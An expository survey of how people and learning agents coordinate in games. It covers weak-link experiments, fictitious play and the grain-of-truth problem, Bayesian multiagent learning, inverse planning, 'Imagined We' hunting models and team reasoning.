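Weber cites experiments in which talking before play helped small groups, but large groups still found coordination difficult. A suggestion from outside would be simpler, and it raises the question from the hot-dog game of whether people need common knowledge or something less.

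Devetag and colleagues tested this with 90 students in Rome, who played the weak-link game in pairs for 13 rounds, changing partners at random each round. They chose this setup because Van Huyck and colleagues had found that such pairs coordinated badly. Payoffs were proportional to those in the original game, with 13 euros each if both picked 7, and the students were paid for one randomly chosen round.

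After three ordinary rounds, most of the students received a suggestion to pick 7, which explained that both partners would earn the most if they both did so. In one condition, the suggestion appeared on each student's screen every round, but nothing indicated that anyone else had received it. In another, each student clicked a button to send the suggestion to their partner, received the same message from them, and was notified that the partner had read theirs. This gave the pair shared knowledge of depth 2. In a third, the experimenter made the suggestion common knowledge by reading it aloud once, before round 4. Students in every condition predicted the average choice before that round.

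| Condition | Students | Average prediction for round 4 | Both partners picked 7, rounds 4–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 16 | 4.57 | 13.8% |
| Suggestion seen on own screen | 30 | 5.47 | 27.3% |
| Suggestion exchanged as messages | 26 | 6.18 | 52% |
| Suggestion read aloud | 18 | 5.88 | 28.8% |

The rate of success roughly doubled when students saw the suggestion privately or heard it read aloud, and nearly quadrupled when they exchanged it as messages. Reading it aloud worked only about as well as showing it privately, which surprised Devetag and colleagues, who had expected success to rise with each level of knowledge. Repetition does not seem to explain this result, because the same pattern appeared in round 4, just after the announcement. In that round, 60% of the students who had heard the suggestion picked 7, as did almost as large a share of those with private screens and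 80% of those who had exchanged messages.

The messages may have worked as promises, since a student who sends "pick 7" to a partner appears to be committing to that choice and may feel bound by it. To check this, Devetag and colleagues repeated the exchange with wording that made clear that the advice came from the experimenter and that the students were only passing it on. The share picking 7 was then statistically indistinguishable from the shares in the private-screen and read-aloud conditions. Depth 2 therefore did not explain why the messages had been effective.

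These results look inconsistent with the hot-dog game, where a loudspeaker made people much more willing to take the risk, perhaps because students who saw the suggestion privately guessed that everyone else had the same screen. They probably did, since their predictions of what others would do rose too. If so, they were acting on more than the private knowledge that the design gave them. The announcement also gave players no new information about the payoffs, which they could all already see. The samples were small, and the statistical tests pool choices that the same few people made over ten rounds, so they overstate how certain the differences are.

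Reading advice aloud seems to matter in some larger groups. Devetag and colleagues cite an experiment in which Chaudhuri and colleagues had each generation of players leave advice for the next. Groups reached the best outcome only when everyone received all the advice and heard it read aloud. When everyone received it on paper and knew that the others had it too, groups ended up at the worst outcome. In a large group, small doubts about whether each of the other players has read the advice and taken it seriously add up to a large doubt that all of them have.

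### Choosing partners

A group can also avoid the worst outcome by excluding players who make little effort. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel let players choose whom to interact with, and groups of all sizes reached the fully efficient outcome. Players earned 40% to 60% more than they did without that choice. In early rounds, high-effort players excluded low-effort ones, who then raised their effort. Skyrms found much the same in his models of stag hunters who can choose their companions.

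Groups whose members are already close may coordinate well without excluding anyone. Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2022) measured how close the members of real groups felt to one another, then had them play weak-link games. The closest groups were very likely to reach the better equilibria, and this result held up in a preregistered replication. An exploratory analysis suggests that close groups do better mainly because their members expect more of one another, rather than because they care more about each other's earnings.

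## Two learners trying to predict each other

People who learn about each other change what they are studying, because each acts on what they have learned and the other learns from that action. In the weak-link experiments, a player who chose a lower number because the group's minimum had been low gave everyone else a reason to choose a lower number too. The theory mostly concerns a simpler case, in which two players meet repeatedly and each tries to predict the other from past play.

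### A pair that never matches

Ada and Ben each choose left or right in every round. Both earn 1 if they choose the same side and nothing if they don't. Both follow fictitious play, a rule economists have studied since the 1950s. Each counts how often the other has chosen each side, treats those frequencies as the probabilities for the next round, and chooses the best response, which in this game is the side with the higher count.

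Before the first round, neither has seen the other choose, so each starts with weights that express a hunch about what the other will do. Ada gives left 1.5 and right 1, and Ben gives left 1 and right 1.5. After every round, each adds 1 to the weight of the side the other chose.

| Round | Ada's weights for Ben (left : right) | Ada plays | Ben's weights for Ada (left : right) | Ben plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
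| 1 | 1.5 : 1 | Left | 1 : 1.5 | Right |
| 2 | 1.5 : 2 | Right | 2 : 1.5 | Left |
| 3 | 2.5 : 2 | Left | 2 : 2.5 | Right |
| 4 | 2.5 : 3 | Right | 3 : 2.5 | Left |

In every round, each learner wrongly predicts which side the other will choose. Seeing the other's actual choice turns a lead of 0.5 for one side into a lead of 0.5 for the other, so both learners switch and their choices never match.

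Ada's estimate of the chance that Ben will go left runs 0.60, 0.43, 0.56, 0.45, and after 100 rounds it is 0.502. Ben's estimates also approach one half. They would hold the same beliefs in the equilibrium where both toss coins, but coin-tossers would match half the time. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, observes that when each player has two actions, the frequencies each player records always converge to an equilibrium, but the combinations of actions they actually play may fit no equilibrium. He finds it more disturbing that in some larger games even the frequencies fail to converge, and play cycles in ways that are obvious to an outsider but never detected by the players.

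One mistake is enough to end Ada and Ben's run of mismatches. Suppose Ben means to go right in round 3 but goes left instead. They match, and the weights on left and right become 3.5 to 2 for Ada and 3 to 2.5 for Ben. Both now favour left, and every further round adds to the weight on left.

A short memory can also help when combined with randomness. If each learner remembered only the last round and copied the other's move, they would keep swapping sides after a mismatch. Suppose instead that each remembers two rounds, picks one at random and copies what the other did in it. After two opposite mismatches, they have an even chance of matching in the next round. If they match, they have an even chance of matching on the same side again. Once they have matched twice in a row on one side, they remember only that side, so they stay there. If they miss this chance, they get others, and eventually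 they succeed.

### A grain of truth

Nachbar points out that fictitious play is exactly what a Bayesian would do if she cared only about the current round and believed that her partner goes left with some fixed, unknown probability. Ada and Ben therefore update their beliefs correctly, but each starts from the false assumption that the other does not react to the past.

Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* that if Bayesian players' initial beliefs do not rule out what actually happens, the players learn to predict each other accurately and their play comes to resemble an equilibrium.

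The precise statement needs a broad notion of strategy. In a repeated game, a strategy gives a player's choice, possibly a random one, after every possible history, so it includes the way that player learns. A prior is a probability distribution over the other player's strategies. Suppose that

- each player knows their own payoffs, discounts future rewards, and plays a best response to their prior, and
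- any set of possible courses of play that has positive probability under the strategies actually chosen also has positive probability under each player's beliefs.

Then, with probability one, each player's forecasts of future play eventually stay within any given margin of error, and play stays within that margin of an approximate equilibrium of the repeated game. Players may still be wrong about what would have happened if they had acted differently.

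A simpler condition, called a grain of truth, guarantees the second requirement. The condition holds if a player's prior gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other player is really using. Suppose that Ben's strategy involves no randomness and Ada gives it a prior probability of 1/100. Her prior must then give at least 1/100 to the whole sequence of moves he makes. Each time she gives his actual next move a probability of one half or less, the probability of the sequence so far falls by at least half. Seven such falls would take it below 1/100, so there can be at most six, however long they play. With a prior probability of one in a million, there could be at most 19.

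A pattern in someone's behaviour is easy to mistake for their strategy. Suppose Ada suspects, with probability 1/100, that Ben simply alternates between right and left, and otherwise keeps her earlier beliefs. Ben still follows fictitious play.

| Round | Ada's forecast that Ben goes left | Ada plays | Ben plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | Left | Right |
| 2 | 0.44 | Right | Left |
| 3 | 0.52 | Left | Right |
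| 4 | 0.52 | Left | Left |
| 5 | 0.42 | Right | Left |
| 6 | 0.60 | Left | Left |

By round 4 the theory that Ben alternates has become plausible enough for Ada to act on, and she matches him. But Ben is following the majority of her past choices, and he alternated only because she did. Her extra left keeps him on left in round 5, when she expects him to go right. She drops the theory and returns to counting. By then the counts happen to favour left on both sides, so they match from round 6 onwards. Her prior never contained Ben's real strategy, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem did not guarantee this success, which came by luck.

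### Why the grain is hard to supply

No prior would let Ada learn to predict every strategy Ben might use, because for any forecasting method there is an opponent who always does whatever the method rates as less likely. She has to leave some strategies out, and Nachbar asks whether she can do so without assuming in advance that she and Ben are coordinated.

One of his examples has a prior with three kinds of partner: one who always goes left, one who always goes right, and one who tosses a coin every round. Ada thinks "always left" is more likely than "always right", and Ben thinks the opposite. In round 1 she goes left and he goes right. Each then expects the other to repeat that move, so they swap sides in round 2. Each has now seen the other switch sides, which only the coin-tosser would do. Every choice is equally good against a coin-tosser, so it is optimal for Ada to stay on the right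 and for Ben to stay on the left. They can mismatch for ever, each convinced that the other is tossing a coin, and no evidence will change their minds because a coin could produce any sequence of moves.

Adding more strategies to the list does not cure the problem. Nachbar calls the strategies on the list conventional, and requires the list to be neutral. Roughly, it must not depend on the payoffs, it must treat the players and their actions alike, and it must include strategies that do not randomise. It must also include simple variants of anything on it, so that if "copy the last move" is there, "do the opposite of the last move" is there too. He then asks for two things at once:

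- whichever conventional strategies the two players use, each learns to predict the course of play, and
- each player has a conventional strategy that is a best response to their prior.

His theorem is that no priors achieve both if the players are impatient enough and neither has a weakly dominant action, meaning one that is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the other player does. In many games, including matching pennies and various coordination games, the theorem holds however patient the players are. Nachbar (1997), the published version, describes each player as choosing a strategy that the other was certain they would not use. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, extends the theorem to a wider set of conditions.

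For any conventional strategy of Ada's that does not randomise, Ben has a strategy that defeats it after every history, which in their game means always going to the other side. By neutrality, this spoiler strategy is also on the list. If Ada can learn to predict every strategy on the list, she can learn to predict the spoiler, and she would then stop following a strategy that fails in every round. Her strategy was therefore not a best response to her prior. The same argument applies to every other strategy on the list, and randomising does not help, because a random strategy is optimal only if every choice it might make is optimal.

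For example, the infinitely many possible computer programs can be put in a numbered list, so a prior can give each one some weight. A player with that prior would learn to predict any program. Nachbar shows that no program can compute a best response to this prior, or even come arbitrarily close. If two players both held such priors and best-responded to them, they would have to act in ways that no program could, so neither player's prior would include the other's strategy.

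### Predictions that defeat themselves

Nachbar's theorem leaves open whether a cleverer learning method, Bayesian or not, would succeed. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, describe games in which no learning method succeeds.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins if the pennies match and the second wins if they differ, so the only equilibrium is for both to randomise. Foster and Young replace the money with prizes such as an ice-cream cone and a milk shake, and each player knows only their own tastes. If the first player predicts tails, he plays tails. If the second player predicts well, she foresees this and plays heads, which makes the first player's prediction wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them is randomising.

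A rational player randomises only when two actions are exactly equally good. If the second player thinks there is a 0.127 chance of heads, she randomises only if the values she places on the four prizes make her two actions equally good at exactly that probability. Only finitely many histories are possible by any given round, so she could hold only finitely many forecasts, while her values could lie anywhere in a continuous range. The probability of an exact tie is therefore zero, and in every round at least one player is predicting badly.

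That argument covers players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young go on to prove a theorem for players with any degree of patience. They start with a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both to use all their actions with positive probability. Before play begins, each payoff changes by a small random amount, drawn independently from a continuous distribution, and only the player concerned learns it. If the range of these amounts is small enough, then for almost every draw it is certain that

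- at least one player's average squared forecasting error never shrinks to zero, and
- play does not come close to equilibrium.

This holds for every learning rule that uses only observed actions. An outsider may still see regularities, such as heads coming up half the time.

None of this affects Ada and Ben, because if both predict left, both strictly prefer to go left, even if they have a slight private taste for one side. Correct predictions in a coordination game therefore confirm themselves, rather than undermining themselves as they do in matching pennies. Foster and Young have a corollary for every finite game, which shows that if the random changes follow a normal distribution, there is a positive probability that somebody never learns. The corollary holds because these changes have no size limit and will occasionally turn any game into something like matching pennies, so we learn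 little from it about players who know that they want the same thing.

Nachbar's theorem covers many coordination games, but Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that it requires too much of learners there. The strategy that defeats learning in these games, which Norman calls an "evil twin", also harms the player who uses it. If Ben always goes to the opposite side from Ada, he loses his own earnings, so Ada doesn't need a prior that could learn to predict him. Norman requires only that players can learn to predict play that is close to optimal. Under this requirement, the impossibility holds only in games such as matching pennies and rock–paper–scissors, and only when players are not too patient.

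For coordination games, he gives an example in which players do learn. Each player knows that the other's strategy depends on at most a certain number of recent rounds, and starts with a uniform prior over all such strategies. If that number is large enough, these strategies include near-optimal ones that eventually amount to randomising until the players match and then repeating the choice that matched. If two players choose by coin toss until they match, the chance that they still haven't matched after five rounds is 1 in 32. Ada and Ben could still have priors that keep them from coordinating, because the example shows only that learning is possible. But it seems to remove the main reason to think that rational players with common interests could not learn to coordinate.

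### Priors with room for an equal

A more ambitious fix would be to expand Ada's set of possible partners to include players who reason about their partners as she does. An ordinary program that tried to simulate such a partner would never finish, because it would also have to simulate the partner's simulation of itself.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) avoids this problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to give a certain output, even if the program consults the oracle. It avoids contradiction by answering at random in borderline cases. For example, a program might ask the oracle whether the program itself is more than 50% likely to output 1, then do the opposite: output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A firm yes or no would be wrong. But if the oracle answers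 yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the borderline case where the definition of a reflective oracle allows either answer.

The set of programs with access to such an oracle contains the best responses to priors over that set. Bayesian players can therefore best-respond and still have a grain of truth, meaning that each player's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. The randomness in the oracle's answers is probably why Nachbar's spoiler strategy fails here, since that strategy works by acting against a definite prediction.

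Even with a grain of truth, players who have to discover how their situation works may play poorly, because a Bayesian who expects an action to turn out badly may never try it. Leike and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. If every player explores well enough this way, play converges to an approximate equilibrium, however small the allowed margin.

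They describe their solution as purely theoretical. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth et al., 2025) brings the solution somewhat closer to being computable. Its strategies are limit-computable, which means a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, although nobody can tell when they have settled. The paper proves that Bayesian players converge to approximate equilibrium in repeated games with known rules, and that players using Thompson sampling do so when the rules are unknown.

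*Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* describes players who hold one hypothesis at a time about each other's strategies, test it against recent moves, and adopt a new one when it fails. They are only almost rational, but they can abandon a wrong hypothesis about their partner, which a player using fictitious play can never do.

### Which equilibrium they learn

All these positive results concern reaching some equilibrium, which may be a bad one. Two hunters who expect each other to hunt hare will keep hunting hare, and their predictions will always be correct. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) makes the same point about Thompson sampling in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium there, so the outcome depends on the players' priors and on chance.

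The mistakes that rescued Ada and Ben can make matters worse when one equilibrium is safer than the other. Suppose two hunters have Skyrms's payoffs, so that hunting stag is worthwhile only if the partner is at least 75% likely to join, and each predicts the other's choice from the last ten. If both have been hunting stag, three mistakes by one of them within ten choices lead the other to switch to hare. If both have been hunting hare, one of them has to hunt stag by mistake eight times out of ten before the other will join. When each choice has a 5% chance of being a mistake, three or more mistakes occur in about 1% of runs of ten choices, and eight or more in about one in 600 million. This is why hare hunting is so durable in Skyrms's models.

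A player could instead try for the better equilibrium on purpose, if the expected gain outweighs the payoff it might lose by trying. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, designed computer agents that weigh the two. An agent assigns probabilities to the possible payoffs and to its partner's possible strategies. It values an action by what it expects to earn now and by how the resulting information could improve its later decisions.

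They tested the agents on a game in which both players always receive the same payoff. The agents had to discover the payoffs, which varied randomly around the averages below.

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays 1 | 10 | 0 | −20 |
| Agent plays 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent plays 3 | −20 | 0 | 10 |

The game has two best outcomes, each worth 10, and a pair that aims for different ones incurs a heavy penalty. Earlier researchers had built optimistic agents that keep trying for a best outcome, assuming their partner will do its part. These agents reached 10 in almost every run. But Chalkiadakis and Boutilier discounted later rewards, and by that measure both kinds of Bayesian agent earned considerably more than the optimistic agents. When a reward lost 5% of its value with each round of delay, one kind of Bayesian agent reached 10 in 25 of 30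 runs, settled on an outcome worth 2 in one, and reached no equilibrium in four. The other kind reached 10 in 14 runs and settled on 2 in 16.

Settling on 2 can be the right decision. Suppose a pair can either take 2 in every round or accept some rounds at −20 and then earn 10 in every round after that. At that discount rate, the second option is better if there are six or fewer bad rounds. If either rewards lose 25% of their value per round or the penalty is −100, the pair should accept at most one bad round. In the tests with a penalty of −100, agents that started with good information about the payoffs earned more than those without it, but still settled on 2 in 22 or 23 of 30 runs.

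The Bayesian agents did not win every comparison. WoLF-PHC, a general-purpose learning method, reached a best outcome every time in the version with a penalty of −20, and it outearned one of the Bayesian agents when rewards lost value quickly. The Bayesian agents in these tests modelled their partners by fictitious play. They could work out what a move might teach them about the payoffs, but they assumed their moves would not change their partner's behaviour. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier's general framework allows for such changes but leaves realistic models of the partner as an open problem.

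Ada could gain a lot from such a model. If she knew that Ben was counting her moves, she would stay on the left after the first mismatch instead of switching. Ben's weights would then be 2 to 1.5 in favour of left, so he would join her in round 2 and stay there. But if Ben reasons the same way about her, he stays on the right. They then mismatch in every round until one of them decides that the other won't follow. If both decide this at the same time, they swap sides and start again.

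## Hunters on a grid: inferring who is working with whom

Ada and Ben counted each other's moves without considering what the moves were for, as people usually would. When we see a stranger sprint towards a stop as a bus pulls in, we expect her to board it. Inverse planning is a mathematical version of this inference that works back from actions to the goal behind them.

The observer starts with a model of how a person with a given goal would act. Each possible move has a value, *Q*, which is what the person can expect to gain by making that move and planning well afterwards. Because people make mistakes, the model gives each move a probability proportional to exp(*βQ*). If *β* is zero, the person moves at random, and the larger *β* is, the more reliably they choose the best move. Bayes' rule then says that

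P(goal | moves) is proportional to P(goal) × P(first move | goal) × P(second move | goal) × …

where P(goal) is how likely the observer thought the goal was beforehand.

Suppose a hunter starts on a path that runs north for one square and then forks, with a hare to the west and a stag to the east. The observer thinks she is equally likely to want either animal. She first steps north, which she would do either way, so the observer learns nothing about her goal. Then she turns east. If she loses one point for each step, a hunter who wants the hare would lose two points by going east, one for the step and one for coming back. With *β* = 1, such a hunter would go west e², or about 7.4, times as often as east.

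| The hunter's move | Probability if she wants the hare | Probability if she wants the stag | Observer's belief that she wants the stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| East | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

With *β* = 5, the observer would be almost certain after the second move.

Goals are more useful to know than habits. In *Theory of Minds*, Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019) explain that learning that Bob likes ice cream helps to predict what he will do anywhere, while learning that he often goes left and then up helps in only one place.

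A stag hunter is harder to model than someone buying ice cream, because her best move depends on where the other hunters are going. To judge which moves are sensible for her, the observer has to assume something about what she expects the others to do, and they are also trying to predict her.

### One controller for two players

Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Coordinate to cooperate or compete*, get round this circularity by supposing that a cooperating player imagines a single controller who moves everyone. The controller faces an ordinary planning problem, since it has no partner to predict. It maximises

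*w* × (first player's payoff) + (1 − *w*) × (second player's payoff),

where *w* is the weight it gives to the first player. Each player works out what the controller would do and then carries out their own part. To find that part, a player adds up the probabilities of all the joint plans that include each of their possible moves.

This last step loses the link between the players' choices. In one of the games, two players succeed if both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise. Both plans are equally good, so the controller gives each a probability of one half. Each player's own part is then to go clockwise half the time. But since the controller does not exist, the players choose separately and mismatch half the time.

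Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore let players learn from what they have done together. The imagined controller values a joint move more if the pair has made it before. In the model, *β* is 4, so if a past success made clockwise worth an extra half point, each player would go clockwise 88% of the time, and the two would choose the same direction 79% of the time. Further successes would strengthen the habit until it became a convention.

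Another game needs a different remedy, because one player has to walk round the other. The one who walks earns 7 and the one who waits earns 9. The controller weights the first player's reward by *w* and the second's by 1 − *w*. With *w* at 0.5, the total is 8 whoever walks. With *w* at 0.6, letting the first player wait is worth 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 7, or 8.2, and letting the second wait is worth 7.8, so the second player should walk. After each round, the players infer which *w* best explains what they both did, so a player who keeps refusing to walk ends up with the larger share. Unlike the habit of going clockwise, a shared *w* also carries over to new layouts. Until their estimates of *w* converge, however, both players may think they deserve the higher weight, and each waits for the other to move.

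A competing player plans without imagining a controller. They assume that their partner is heading straight for a goal as if alone, and best-respond to that, which makes them a level-1 reasoner. An observer can judge which kind of planning better explains a partner's moves. How much a move reveals depends on the game. If a cooperator would take a certain route 90% of the time and a competitor 10%, seeing it once raises the probability of cooperation from 0.5 to 0.9. If a competitor would take the same route 70% of the time, because it also suits them, the probability rises only to 0.56. Players can then respond to the intention they infer, for example by cooperating with cooperators and competing with competitors.

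To test the model, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues recruited about 50 pairs of people online for each of four games. Each pair played one game for 30 rounds. Players lost one point for each attempted move and none for waiting. A player who reached a square of their own colour earned ten points and ended the round, so both could score only by arriving on the same turn. Two of the games were coordination games and two were social dilemmas, in which a player could gain by rushing ahead and leaving the partner worse off.

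Some pairs found a cooperative plan in every game, but pairs reached their goals together more often in the coordination games than in the dilemmas. Across pairs, the model's predicted rate of cooperation correlated with the real rate at 0.96 or 0.97 in all four games. These figures somewhat overstate how well the model predicts, because it saw all of a pair's earlier rounds before predicting the next one. A rule that expected every pair to repeat its last result would probably have done well too. It is more informative to compare the model with simpler versions that could only cooperate or only compete. Those versions had correlations between 0.60 and 0.91 in the coordination games, but no higher than 0.45 in the dilemmas, and slightly below zero in one of them. The model therefore needed to be able to switch between cooperating and competing to predict what people did in the dilemmas.

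### Three hunters and five possible arrangements

Two players can either work together or compete. With three players, all of them can work together, any two can team up while the third acts alone, or each can act alone. Shum and colleagues built a model of an observer who has to infer which of these arrangements the players are in.

The model combines two ways of planning. Hunters on the same team plan as though a single controller moved them all to maximize the team's total reward. A hunter acting alone best-responds to the others, treating their predicted moves as part of the environment. These two ways of planning can be nested. For example, hunter A might best-respond to a team of B and C who are cooperating against him and expect him to ignore them. Ordinary level-*k* reasoning is the special case in which nobody plans as a team.

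Shum and colleagues designed nine scenes, each with three hunters, two stags and two hares on a grid. Hares stay still, and a hunter who catches one earns a point. Stags move away from nearby hunters, so hunters have to corner them. To catch a stag, at least two hunters must step onto its square at the same moment, and they split 20 points. The first catch of any kind ends the game.

These rewards make the stag very attractive. A hunter who shares one with a single partner gets 10, so the risk threshold against a certain hare is only 0.1. A hunter who turns aside for a hare also ends the hunt for everybody. At the moment of capture, this could lose the team 19 points, and with *β* = 1 a team planner would choose the hare over the stag with odds of about one in 180 million. Because that choice is so unlikely for a team, one late move can overturn what the observer believed before.

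In the first experiment, 37 Americans watched the scenes unfold and used sliders to rate, at three moments in each, whether each pair of hunters was cooperating. In one scene, B and C seemed about to corner a stag until C went for a hare instead. In another, A followed B towards a stag and then turned back for a hare. That single reversal flipped both the participants' judgements and the model's. The model also matched people's judgements when all three hunters were a team and when only two were, often after a single move.

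The model's predictions matched participants' judgements more closely when it averaged over all the arrangements, weighted by their probability, than when it used only the most likely one. Even so, its predictions were more extreme than those of participants, who changed their minds more gradually. In one scene, though, participants identified B and C as a team sooner than the model did. The model initially gave every arrangement equal probability, and its predictions came closer to human judgements when Shum and colleagues raised the starting probability of cooperation. People may expect others to cooperate, but this result is weak evidence for that because the researchers adjusted the starting probability after seeing the data.

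In the second experiment, people predicted each hunter's next move. The model's predictions had a correlation above 0.7 with theirs, and level-*k* reasoning without team planning did noticeably worse. This time, averaging over arrangements made little difference, perhaps because participants had to name one move and could not express uncertainty.

The judgements may have a simpler explanation. Hunters have to converge on a stag to catch it, so an observer who only tracked which hunters were getting closer together might reach many of the same conclusions. Shum and colleagues varied the layouts to make such shortcuts less useful, but they accept that ruling them out would take other tasks, such as ones in which a teammate helps from a distance by holding a door open. The method also needs much more computation for larger groups, because the number of ways to divide hunters into teams rises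 from five for three hunters to 115,975 for ten.

### An imagined "We"

Unlike an observer, who can wait for more evidence, a hunter has to act while still unsure what the group is doing. Tang, Gong and colleagues (2022) study hunters in this position in *Exploring an Imagined “We” in Human Collective Hunting*, which extends a two-hunter model that Tang and others published in 2020. They use Margaret Gilbert's idea that people who jointly commit to a goal do so "as a body". In their model, every hunter privately imagines a single agent called "We" that controls all the hunters as if they were its limbs. Each hunter tries to infer which stag "We" is after.

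In each cycle, a hunter picks a stag at random, weighted by how likely she thinks it is to be the joint target. She works out how the whole team should chase it and does her own part. Then she looks at what everybody did and updates her beliefs by inverse planning, treating the team as one agent.

Suppose three hunters start out thinking that "We" is equally likely to want the left or the right stag, and that each hunter has an 80% chance of moving towards the stag she has picked. Two go left and one goes right. Those moves had a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.128, if "We" wanted the left stag, and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.032, if "We" wanted the right one. All three hunters, including the one who went right, now believe with probability 0.8 that "We" wants the left stag. If all three go left on the next move, that probability rises above 0.99.

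With only two hunters and one move each way, the evidence is balanced, so neither learns anything. But each picks again at random, so they have an even chance of agreeing next time and don't keep mismatching forever as Ada and Ben do.

Tang and colleagues had 11 teams of three students play a hunting game in real time, with one, two or four stags on the screen. Each time a player touched a stag, the whole team earned a point. The stags were faster than the hunters, so a team did best by chasing one stag together. The players could communicate only by moving their dots.

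The researchers then ran the same game with Imagined We hunters and with "reward-sharing" hunters, which learned by trial and error to maximise a reward that all three received equally, without representing a joint target. With one stag, the two kinds of hunter behaved identically, because the Imagined We hunters used the same learned skills once they had chosen a stag. Their behaviour differed when there was more than one stag to choose from.

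| | More stags to choose from | Long touches, with two or four stags |
|---|---|---|
| Human teams | Scored most with four | Largest share |
| Imagined We | Score did not change significantly | Middle |
| Reward sharing | Score fell at each step | Smallest share |

A long touch lasted at least three time steps, which suggested that the hunters had cornered the stag. Neither the people nor the programs were told to aim for long touches, and Tang and colleagues devised the measure after seeing the scores.

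They also measured how evenly each team spread its touches over the stags. With two stags, the Imagined We hunters concentrated their touches the most, followed by the humans and then the reward-sharing hunters. With four, humans and Imagined We hunters did not differ significantly, but the paper says both spread their touches more evenly than the reward-sharing hunters. That contradicts its conclusion about commitment and may be a wording error.

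In a last test, Tang and colleagues replaced one person in the recorded hunts with a program. An Imagined We hunter's targets matched the replaced person's much more closely than a reward-sharing hunter's did. But the other hunters and the stags were recordings, so they could not respond to the program.

A later study, *Joint commitment in human cooperative hunting through an “Imagined We”* (2025), filled that gap by letting people and programs hunt together. Imagined We hunters cooperated successfully with live human partners. Both human and Imagined We teams maintained their performance regardless of the number or speed of the prey. Observers gave every member of these teams credit for a catch, including members who were far from the prey at the time.

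### When the copies do not align

Each hunter has its own private copy of the "we", and these copies can differ. In one demonstration from *Joint commitment in human cooperative hunting through an "Imagined We"*, a program acting as an Imagined We hunter joins a human in chasing one prey animal. A second human then comes over to the same animal, just as the program switches to another. For a while each correction undoes another, as when people in a corridor step aside in the same direction, but all three eventually converge.

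A teammate who never responds does more damage. In another demonstration, two people chase one animal while a reward-sharing hunter keeps following a different one. One of the people eventually gives up the joint chase, and all three end up pursuing separate prey. Watching each other's moves aligns the hunters' copies of "We" only if those moves depend on the goal they infer for "We".

Private information adds a difficulty, because each copy should contain only what everyone can see. In *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation*, Stacy, Li and colleagues (2021) simulate two agents on a grid of coloured shapes. Only one agent knows which shape is the target. Reaching it earns both agents 8 points, and each step loses them 1. The informed agent can walk there or name one feature, such as "red" or "circle". With nine shapes, every possible hint fits at least two.

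The receiver can still narrow the choice by considering which red shapes "we" would want the receiver to fetch. If the target were right beside the informed agent, that agent would have fetched it without giving a hint. When a hint was the best option, Imagined We agents earned 71.5% of what a controller with full information would have earned. Agents who considered only who was better placed to fetch each shape earned 19.4%. Pairs whose receivers considered only what the words could mean earned 3.7%, mostly because the informed agent thought a hint too risky to try.

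The Imagined We also has a limitation that better alignment would not fix. It always sends all three hunters after the same stag, whereas a team that divides its work has to agree on more than a single target. Human teams scored more with four stags than with two, and Tang and colleagues suggest that the third hunter sometimes went elsewhere when the other two had a stag under control.

### Whether hunting together needs a "We"

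The poor results of the reward-sharing hunters do not prove that hunters need shared intentions. In *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, Tsutsui and colleagues trained predators that could only learn to associate events with rewards, yet they came to hunt in complementary roles, with one chasing the prey while another lay in ambush. Tang and colleagues' comparison therefore shows only that one learning method did poorly when it had several targets to choose from. Other methods or longer training might have done better.

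Chimpanzees need even less to coordinate. *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* describes a stag hunt by Duguid and colleagues in which two chimpanzees were eating raisins when bananas appeared some metres away. They could get the bananas only by working together, and they would lose the raisins if they left them. In almost every trial, one chimpanzee ran for the bananas and the other followed. They did worse when a barrier made it hard to see each other. They never called or gestured before setting off, whereas human children in the same situation often did.

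The follower in such a pair does not need to imagine a "We", because the leader has already taken the risk. Forber et al. (2025) argue more generally that joint action and the evolution of cooperation do not require complex cognition, even if much human cooperation involves it. Inverse planning seems most useful when following a leader is not enough, either because nobody has committed yet or because the first moves fit several plans.

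### What should we do?

In all the models of joint intention, a player works out the best plan for the group and does their part in it. Economists and philosophers call this team reasoning. Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed the theory from the 1990s onwards, partly to explain how people play a game in which the right choice seems obvious.

In the Hi-Lo game, two players separately choose High or Low. Suppose each gets 10 if both choose High, 9 if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ. Nearly everyone chooses High. Under best-response reasoning, a player should choose High only if they already think the other is at least 47% likely to do so, but they have the same problem predicting the other player's choice, so the reasoning is circular. A team reasoner asks "what should we do?", sees that both choosing High is best for the pair, and chooses High. This avoids the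 circularity because the player evaluates combinations of choices rather than one choice at a time.

Level-*k* reasoning gives the same answer for a different reason. If level 0 chooses at random, a level-1 player gets an average of 5 from High and 4.5 from Low, so level 1 chooses High, and so does every level above. To tell the theories apart, researchers need games in which the best plan for the pair differs from the one that appeals to each player individually.

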